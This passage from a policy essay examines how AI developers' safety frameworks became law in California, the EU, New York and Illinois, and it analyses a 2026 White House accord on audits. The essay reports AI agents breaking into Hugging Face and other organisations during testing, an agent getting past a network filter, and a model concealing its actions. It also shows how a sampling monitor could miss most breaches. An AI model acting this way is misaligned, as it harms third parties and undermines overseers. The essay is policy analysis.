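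The developer has 30 days to publish a change, and until it does, outsiders will be comparing its conduct with a framework it no longer follows. The attorney general could argue that an unpublished amendment doesn't count, since the duties to comply and to publish concern the same document, but the law doesn't settle the point.

SB 53 also gives companies a financial reason to write vaguer frameworks. A statement that a developer "may consider" pausing is harder to violate than a promise to pause at a stated threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions.

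Still, SB 53 makes it riskier to break a promise quietly. Before 2026, xAI could remove its thresholds without explanation and risked at most an unflattering comparison of the two versions. A large developer must now give a reason for such a change, which reporters and its own staff can examine. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 does not penalize a company for openly weakening a rule, but a company that breaks a rule and conceals it may have committed two violations.

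### The European rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

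The Act describes the duties in only a few lines, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and companies that don't sign have to show it some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went further than the Act, but the Act still applies to Meta.

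Under the Code, a developer writes a safety framework much like the ones companies had already published and gives it to the Commission's AI Office. It also submits a report on each model before putting it on the market. It must normally use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer has searched and found no one suitable.

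A developer can revise its framework in Europe too, but the revision must reach the AI Office within five business days and still satisfy the Code. In the filter example, the developer could lower its target only if it could defend the remaining risk as acceptable. The duty to reduce systemic risk is in the Act itself, so a developer can't remove it by deleting a sentence from its framework. But developers still have a good deal of discretion, because the Code lets them define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable.

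The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order better safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are close to what King and Lenox meant by sanctions from "informed outsiders". The public learns less than the Commission, because the fullest reports go to the AI Office and the Code requires public summaries only where they help to manage the risk. California relies more on publication and gives its officials less access.

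The Commission had held these powers for only four months by December 2026, which is not long enough to judge how firmly it will use them.

### New York, Illinois and the question of auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher than California's law. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and required developers to publish safety plans before releasing a model. The final text cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the requirement to publish the plan before release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* mentions only a cap of $1 million per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

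The amended act uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also requires a transparency report by release day, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The act goes further than SB 53 by giving developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). This specialist office might eventually fix the problem of vague frameworks without new legislation.

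In early July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as part of a wider shift from self-reporting to verification. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

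| | Main duties apply from | Time to report a serious incident | Outside check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act and Code) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | The Commission can inspect documents and test models |
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No required audit; the attorney general can sue |
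| New York (RAISE) | January 2027 | 72 hours | New state office with power to write rules |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | Independent audit every year |

External audits help because outsiders can't see most breaches. If a developer promises to limit which employees can reach its model weights, an auditor can check the access records, which readers of the framework can't. But a compliance audit compares a company's conduct with its own rules, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year, much as an employer in New York City can publish a bad result and still comply with the hiring law.

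It also matters who the auditors are, because the company being audited usually chooses and pays them. Two California bills from 2025 addressed this. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a legal defence against lawsuits over harm. This would have rewarded companies for accepting scrutiny, but it would also have given them a reason to seek the most lenient certifier and made it harder for injured people to win compensation if the certifier made a mistake. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, created a way for the public to report their misconduct, and set rules on conflicts of interest. This is closer to the professional accountability that Mittelstadt found missing in AI development, though it would have applied to auditors,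 not the engineers who build the systems.

### The first allegation and the first lawsuit

About a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. The two disagreed over what OpenAI's framework required. Before 2026, this would have been an argument about a company's own policy, but under SB 53 a developer that fails to follow its framework breaks the law and can be fined.

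OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were only for models that can work independently for long periods, and that indirect tests and internal experts had found no such ability in this model. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

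OpenAI's claim that its wording was "ambiguous" may help it less in court than in public. The good-faith defence in SB 53 covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework, so a judge would have to decide what the framework required. If a company could win by pointing to its own unclear drafting, companies would have even more reason to write vaguely. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the episode embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company can choose its own plan and only has to follow it and be honest about it. No penalty seems to have followed.

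California's first major lawsuit against a frontier developer relied on other laws. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

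The Unfair Competition Law has advantages over SB 53 for a case like this. It doesn't require a catastrophe, it covers misleading statements wherever the company made them, and a court can order changes to how the company tests its models. But the fines are small. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. The court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people a statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

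OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations by the end of November. OpenAI opposed Wiener's earlier bill in 2024 but has since asked California to expand SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal). A company may support regulation for several reasons, including that its rivals would bear the same costs.

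### Which promises count as deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has long been able to act against companies that break voluntary promises. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which the agency defines as statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

Privacy policies show how this works. For years few American laws required most companies to have one, but a company that published a policy and ignored it risked an FTC case. Facebook settled such a case with an order that became final in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The main limitation is that the FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it, which took seven years with Facebook.

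On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The agency may not bring a case, and it may not consider safety frameworks to be promises to consumers. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own laws. In August, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned the company that it may have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

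These laws do not cover every empty statement. A café can advertise the best coffee in the world without committing fraud, because no reasonable customer takes such a claim, known in law as puffery, as fact. Courts have applied the same reasoning to corporate ethics. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated its published code of conduct. Shareholders sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against them, describing the code as "inherently aspirational". Most of the AI principles of 2018 would probably be treated the same way, because a court could hardly find that Google's aim to "be socially beneficial" was false on a particular date.

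A specific clause in a safety framework is easier to treat as a statement of fact than a vague one. If a developer writes that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, a court can check whether it did. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a federal judge let investors pursue some claims about BP's specific descriptions of its safety system but dismissed others based on vaguer assurances. A framework that says a company "may utilize" a threshold is probably safe from such claims. Courts have not yet decided how to treat other framework clauses. The California case may provide an early answer, since phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" are much vaguer than a claim of constant monitoring.

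Deception law also has little effect on a promise that a company withdraws before breaking it. Google's 2018 exclusion of weapons was specific enough to be more than puffery, but it was not deceptive as long as Google kept it. Google withdrew the exclusion in February 2025, so weapons work after that date would not contradict a current promise.

### What companies tell investors

Securities law becomes more important as developers sell shares to the public. A company that files a registration statement for a share offering is liable to buyers if the document contains a materially false statement, and the buyers don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. Congress gave listed companies some protection for predictions that turn out wrong, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A developer that told investors it always uses external testers, when it had stopped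 doing so, would run a considerable risk of liability.

Anthropic warned in an amended registration statement filed on 10 November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The four non-profits suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in that case present the warning as an admission of danger. The warning also protects Anthropic, because investors who have read it will find it hard to claim they weren't told of the risk.

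Securities law is a poor substitute for safety regulation because it compensates investors for their losses. It works best when a broken promise becomes public and the share price falls. If skipping a test lets a company launch early and its share price rises, shareholders have no loss to recover, however much danger the company has created for everyone else.

### A developer skips an external test

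A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion has committed in its framework to have an outside laboratory test each major model, before release, for its ability to help with biological weapons. The laboratory needs ten more days. A rival is about to launch, and the developer expects each day's lead to be worth $20 million, so it releases the model without the test and gains $200 million.

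One of Google's 2018 principles called for testing "in appropriate cases". Under a principle like that, a developer that skipped a test could say the case wasn't an appropriate one. It would not have to tell anyone about the missing test, and nobody who found out could impose a penalty.

The Seoul commitments improve the position a little. They call for companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", but the developer has also published a more specific promise and agreed to be transparent about how it applies that promise. If the laboratory or a journalist revealed what had happened, critics could point to the promise the developer had broken. The British and South Korean governments could complain, but the developer would keep the $200 million.

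SB 53 changes more, because the developer has to publish a report by release day that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. If it skipped the test, it can disclose that, leave the information out or lie, and each of these gives the attorney general evidence or a further violation. Failing to follow the framework could bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is about ten and a half minutes' turnover for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. If the developer also published an incomplete report and falsely claimed to have complied, three maximum fines would come to $3 million, or about half an hour's turnover, and it would still be $197 million ahead.

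The EU AI Act requires evaluation but doesn't say that an outsider must do it, so skipping an external test isn't automatically illegal. A developer that signed the Code of Practice needs an outside evaluator unless an exception applies, and one that didn't sign has to show that its own testing was good enough. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

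| | Would outsiders learn of the skipped test? | Who could impose a penalty? | Maximum fine for the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of 2018 | Only through a leak | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments | Perhaps, if the company reports openly | Nobody | None |
| SB 53 | Yes, if the company's report is honest | California's attorney general | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office should | The European Commission | $1.5 billion |

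By the earlier formula, a penalty deters the developer only if the expected penalty exceeds the $200 million gain, so a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to get caught. The maximum European fine would deter it if the chance of paying exceeded about 13%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a fine of $150 million, a tenth of the maximum, would leave the developer better off. The Commission's power to order the model off the market may therefore worry the company more than the fine. In California the bigger threats are probably the publicity, the lawsuit and the chance that an employee reports the violation.

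The developer could instead have deleted its promise of external testing the day before release. In California it would then have to publish an explanation but would not be fined, while in Europe it would have to meet the same requirements as before.

### Attempts to override the states

Technology companies and the Trump administration argue that different laws in different states will slow American AI companies. The Senate rejected a broad ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws. Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)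 reports that House Republican leaders quickly endorsed the plan but would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

On 1 July the FTC also proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's first AI Act to the extent that they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the agency has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the past year's main federal attempts to override these laws was a statute. An executive order can direct federal officials and threaten to withhold money, but it cannot repeal SB 53.

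Congress could do so, and the most detailed proposal would have replaced the state laws with rules that were stricter in places. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to give licensed auditors full access to records, staff and systems every six months, and could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A daily fine is harder to ignore than a single one, but even at the maximum rate a violation would have to continue for 200 days to wipe out the gain in the skipped-test example. The audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

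Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. On 19 November Trahan called instead for a federal minimum that states can exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January in that month's elections. Her position matters more as a result. The party doesn't have the two-thirds majority needed to override a presidential veto, so replacing the state laws would still take an agreement between the parties.

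SB 53 already has an exception for cases where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Several developers now have large contracts with the Pentagon, so the exception could matter if such a contract restricted what they could disclose.

### How long the law took this time

The first laws based on the frontier commitments arrived much faster than those based on the ethics principles.

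| Step | Date | Time since the White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 2 years |
| Newsom signs SB 53 | September 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
| SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| The Commission can fine developers | August 2026 | 3 years |
| RAISE takes effect | January 2027 | 3 years 5 months |
| Illinois audits begin | January 2028 | 4 years 5 months |

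SB 53's legal duties took effect 2 years and 5 months after the first White House commitments, and 2 years and 3 months after Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. The gap between the European guidelines and the legal duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit is 8 years and 8 months.

The European dates are weaker evidence that the commitments produced law, because legislators were already negotiating rules for general-purpose models when the companies went to the White House. California's law is more directly connected to the commitments, since it requires the same kind of document that the companies had promised at Seoul. That also helps explain why it came so quickly. Under the European guidelines, legislators still had to work out what fairness or oversight should mean for a bank or a hospital, whereas SB 53 mostly lets developers decide how safe a model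 has to be. Independent audits, which Mittelstadt recommended for AI in 2019, will not be compulsory for frontier developers in any of the three states until Illinois begins requiring them in 2028.

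## The White House accord and the incidents before it, July to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord with President Trump that calls for them to voluntarily hire independent auditors. They signed after a summer of disclosures that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had entered other organisations' computers without permission.

### What the incidents showed about earlier promises

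*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. In the best documented one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability. METR examined the attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. OpenAI's agents also spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system, according to *Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central commentary critical of the large developers. OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government.

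Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in 2023 to test their models for dangerous abilities. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches happened during tests, so keeping that promise had created a danger that the other commitments barely covered. The 2023 security commitment was meant to prevent theft of model weights, whereas these agents got from the developer's computers into someone else's. Safety frameworks do address loss of control, but many of their safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers, restrict customers and do not restrain a model that is still being tested.

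The delay in notifying Australia exposed another gap, the lack of a deadline in the companies' 2023 promise to share information about risks with governments. A developer that told a government late could still claim to have kept the promise.

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before the attack, while executives pressed for faster testing. Ethics staff interviewed in earlier studies had described being in much the same position. Sanger (2026) reports that companies discovered virtually all of the incidents afterwards, which suggests that their monitoring was too weak or too slow to stop an agent during an incident.

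### Pauses and a shelved model

Developers then held back some of their own work, with no law ordering them to. The table gives the likeliest trigger for each step.

| What the developer did | When (2026) | Likeliest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and later limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers | August and September | The "Critical" threshold in its safety framework |
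| OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Announced 31 August | Its own incidents |
| OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools | Late September | An agent that got past a network filter on 20 September |
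| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Results of internal tests |

Only the first of these clearly came from a framework. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its framework requires safeguards at that level while a model is still in development, which would explain why OpenAI paused internal work before the launch. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The threshold influenced how OpenAI developed and sold the model but didn't prevent its release.

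The training pauses look more like responses to accidents. OpenAI's August pause, described in its post *Path to Astra*, covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI announced the pause four weeks after discovering its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The company was also dealing with the Critical rating at the time, so the framework may have contributed. Anthropic's pause followed its own disclosures more directly. OpenAI attributed the September pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier probing of US government sites, which OpenAI had disclosed hours before.

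OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive of these, because the company had a finished product that it could have tried to sell. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within the limits testers had authorised. Sanger writes that it showed high levels of what OpenAI calls deception, meaning that it covered up its actions. Both accounts could be true. Sanger attributes the decision to test results and mentions no threshold, so OpenAI's managers could perhaps have made it without a framework. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost less than a developer with no other new model would have.

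Legal exposure may have influenced all of this. OpenAI faced a class action under California's computer-access law, the FTC had been investigating for weeks, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Duball, its prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Companies in that position have good reason to look careful, and outsiders can't tell how much of their caution comes from real concern about the danger.

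Antitrust law can also discourage restraint. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing developers of coordinating to "pace" AI development. A developer that pauses alone runs little risk of such a suit, but agreeing to pause together, which worked best in the earlier example of two developers, exposes developers to one.

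OpenAI ended its August pause on schedule. It said it would end the September pause once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI could judge.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the pledges as giving evaluators much the same access as employees.

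An evaluator with an employee's access could read the logs of a training run, or notice that a team had skipped a check, before the company decided what to publish. Sanger compares such evaluators to the inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear sites. AI evaluators are less independent, because a developer invites them and could presumably ask them to leave, whereas nuclear inspectors answer to the agency. The evaluators' usefulness depends largely on whether they may publish what they find.

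No framework seems to have required these pledges. They followed Amodei's essay and a week of alarming headlines after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. It is unclear how far either company had carried out its pledge by early December. Evaluators also take on risk. AI Central reports that the FTC planned to compel testimony from both the developers and METR, which had investigated several of the incidents.

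### The text of the accord

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. He signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. It runs to 308 words by AI Central's count, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of them. The companies agreed that each of them should have four layers of protection:

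1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
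4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

It is debatable how much of this is a promise. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the companies "should" adopt the four layers, which sounds like advice. But the last sentence commits each signatory to the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them, so a company would struggle to argue that it had only endorsed these measures.

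The accord is weaker than the pledges on embedded evaluators. Sanger says the signatories agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, but the published wording requires only an auditor or evaluator, who could be an accountant visiting once a year.

### Would anyone notice a breach?

Some breaches of the accord would be easy to recognise, such as a company having no outside auditor or no board committee. Compliance with the first layer is much harder to judge, because the accord does not define "robust" and the auditor has to assess only whether the controls work as the company itself intends.

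Suppose a developer's control is to review one agent session in every hundred, chosen at random. If agents break into another company's systems during ten sessions, the chance that the developer reviews none of them is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The control would still be operating as intended, and an auditor who confirmed that the developer reviewed 1% of sessions could give it a clean report.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that companies don't have to publish their audits. The public may therefore not see even a bad report, and may have to rely on the companies' own statements that they passed. The article also notes that the text sets no testing methods or auditor qualifications, and doesn't require the board committee to do anything in particular when an auditor finds a serious problem.

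The accord sets no penalty and names no agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the FTC could punish a company that publicly makes these commitments and then breaks them. An FTC case would probably succeed against a company that claimed to have an auditor and had none, but a court might dismiss the word "robust" as puffery.

The Cato Institute also worries about unwritten penalties. The government can hurt a developer through measures such as export controls or the loss of Pentagon business, and the accord does not limit when it may use them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this concern is realistic. A company might comply with the accord because it fears the president, but that fear would not necessarily depend on how safe its models are.

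The accord has no withdrawal procedure and no end date. The closest precedent is the set of voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to President Biden. FedScoop asked the companies after the 2024 election whether they would keep those commitments, and *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only a few said they would. Inflection AI said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies may treat such commitments as lasting only while the president who received them is in office.

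### More structure and less disclosure than in 2023

Four of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments in July 2023 also signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nvidia had joined the earlier commitments that September, and xAI had never signed them. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

| Subject | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
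|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Attack major new models to find dangers | Monitor models throughout training and deployment |
| Outside checks | Experts help with the attacks | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Oversight inside the company | No general structure | An internal team and a board committee |
| Models that break into other systems | Test for dangerous cyber abilities | Controls to ensure that models don't do it |
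| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings between companies to set standards |
| Theft of model weights | Protect unreleased weights | No specific promise |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Yes | No |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | Yes | No |
| Public reports on models | Yes | No |
| Research on social risks, and AI for social problems | Yes | No |

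The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on how a company organises itself. Companies promise to tell a particular group of directors about a failed safety check, which none promised in 2023, and the clause on hacking directly addresses what went wrong in the summer. But outsiders can check less. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments from published documents, whereas a similar exercise for the accord could establish little beyond whether each company had named an auditor and a committee. The accord doesn't cancel the earlier commitments, so a company that signed both is still committed to publishing its reports.

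The 2023 pledge and the accord also differ in what came next. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that its drafters knew voluntary promises wouldn't be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. According to Crowell & Moring, Trump had taken a limited step towards government oversight in June 2026, when he ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The firm reads the accord as a move in the other direction, towards companies policing themselves.

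### The dates set in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. SpaceX represented xAI, which it now owns. CNA (2026) quotes a White House statement that set four dates, some in firmer wording than others.

| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" |
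| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" |

The first three are firm commitments, but the fourth, that the committee meet by February, is an aim. That is odd, because calling a meeting is the easiest of the four and is entirely within a company's control. A company whose committee hasn't met by then will have missed a target without breaking a commitment.

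The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the statement gives no date for finishing an audit, so a committee that meets a month later may have no outside report to read. The companies will write their own minimum standards, and the word "internal" suggests that outsiders won't necessarily see them. The announcement due by 31 December is the easiest step for the public to check, much as the easiest step to check after Seoul was whether companies had published a framework by the deadline.

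Even so, a promise with a date is more useful than one without. None of the four dates had arrived by early December, but from January journalists could ask each company to name its auditor. The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due by 1 February, 120 days after Trump announced the group on 4 October. One of the group's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, is also the chairman of the FTC, so the official best placed to treat a broken promise as deception helps run the body negotiating the promises.

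### The argument over self-policing

Supporters of the accord value its flexibility. The Cato Institute argues that companies can adjust their controls as models change, while a detailed statute might quickly become outdated. It also expects audits to help courts distinguish reckless developers from unlucky ones. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the accord "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement that would probably never come. Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start. National Law Review is more doubtful about enforcement but similarly suggests that a rule requiring effective controls and independent testing may remain useful longer than one prescribing how to build a model.

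This is a good argument against writing technical details into law, but it doesn't show that the promise should be voluntary. Congress could require an independent audit and leave the methods to auditors. The bills discussed below try to combine flexibility with legal force.

Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but critics object mainly to the accord's lack of legal force. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing and warned that hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improved, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told the same reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Sanger points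 out that Boeing can't certify its own aircraft and drug companies can't approve their own medicines.

A milder criticism is that little in the accord is new. NEPM notes that the companies already do some of these things or had promised to, and Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety, reach a similar conclusion. If so, the accord will most affect the signatories that were doing the least. Judging by the companies' records over the past three years, xAI might have more to do than Anthropic.

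AI Central argues, more cynically, that the four layers match departments the largest developers already run, so a law based on the accord would cost them almost nothing, while smaller companies and developers of freely downloadable models would have to build those departments from scratch. Ferguson has also described the large developers' safety campaign as a "moat" against competitors. The Cato Institute, though friendlier to the accord, agrees that smaller companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them.

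This argument has some merit, but legislators can limit the problem. California already exempts smaller developers from most of its duties, and the leading federal bill also varies its requirements with company size. The companies' behaviour also doesn't fit the theory especially well. AI Central itself notes that they had spent September asking for stricter rules than the accord contains. If they wanted a law to keep competitors out, the accord was a poor result for them, because it says only that legislation "may" make sense.

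Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord doesn't define who may audit developers or how to handle auditors' conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with checks of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is checking. It might also agree to leave the largest risks out of its review, and customers could then mistake a narrow report for a general endorsement. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work.

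Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and the rules she proposes would help firms like hers compete against unaccredited ones. But the gap she describes is real, and National Law Review also found it. The Cato Institute considers the gap a strength because developers can choose the most knowledgeable auditor without waiting for the government to license one. But the same freedom lets them choose a lenient auditor, so it works only if they want to find their own mistakes.

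Licensing would have difficulties too, because politics could decide who gets a licence. Eastland reports that Trump's officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. A government with that distrust might license less qualified evaluators instead.

### Bills for compulsory review

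The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, comes closest to turning the accord into law. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

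To address Desai's objection, the bill would create a new under secretary of commerce to license the verifiers. The government could also revoke the licence of a verifier whose work was unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model. Verifiers could compete on their methods, but all would have to judge whether a developer had adequately reduced catastrophic risk. This test is harder to pass than the accord's, because a control that reviewed 1% of sessions could operate as intended and still fail it.

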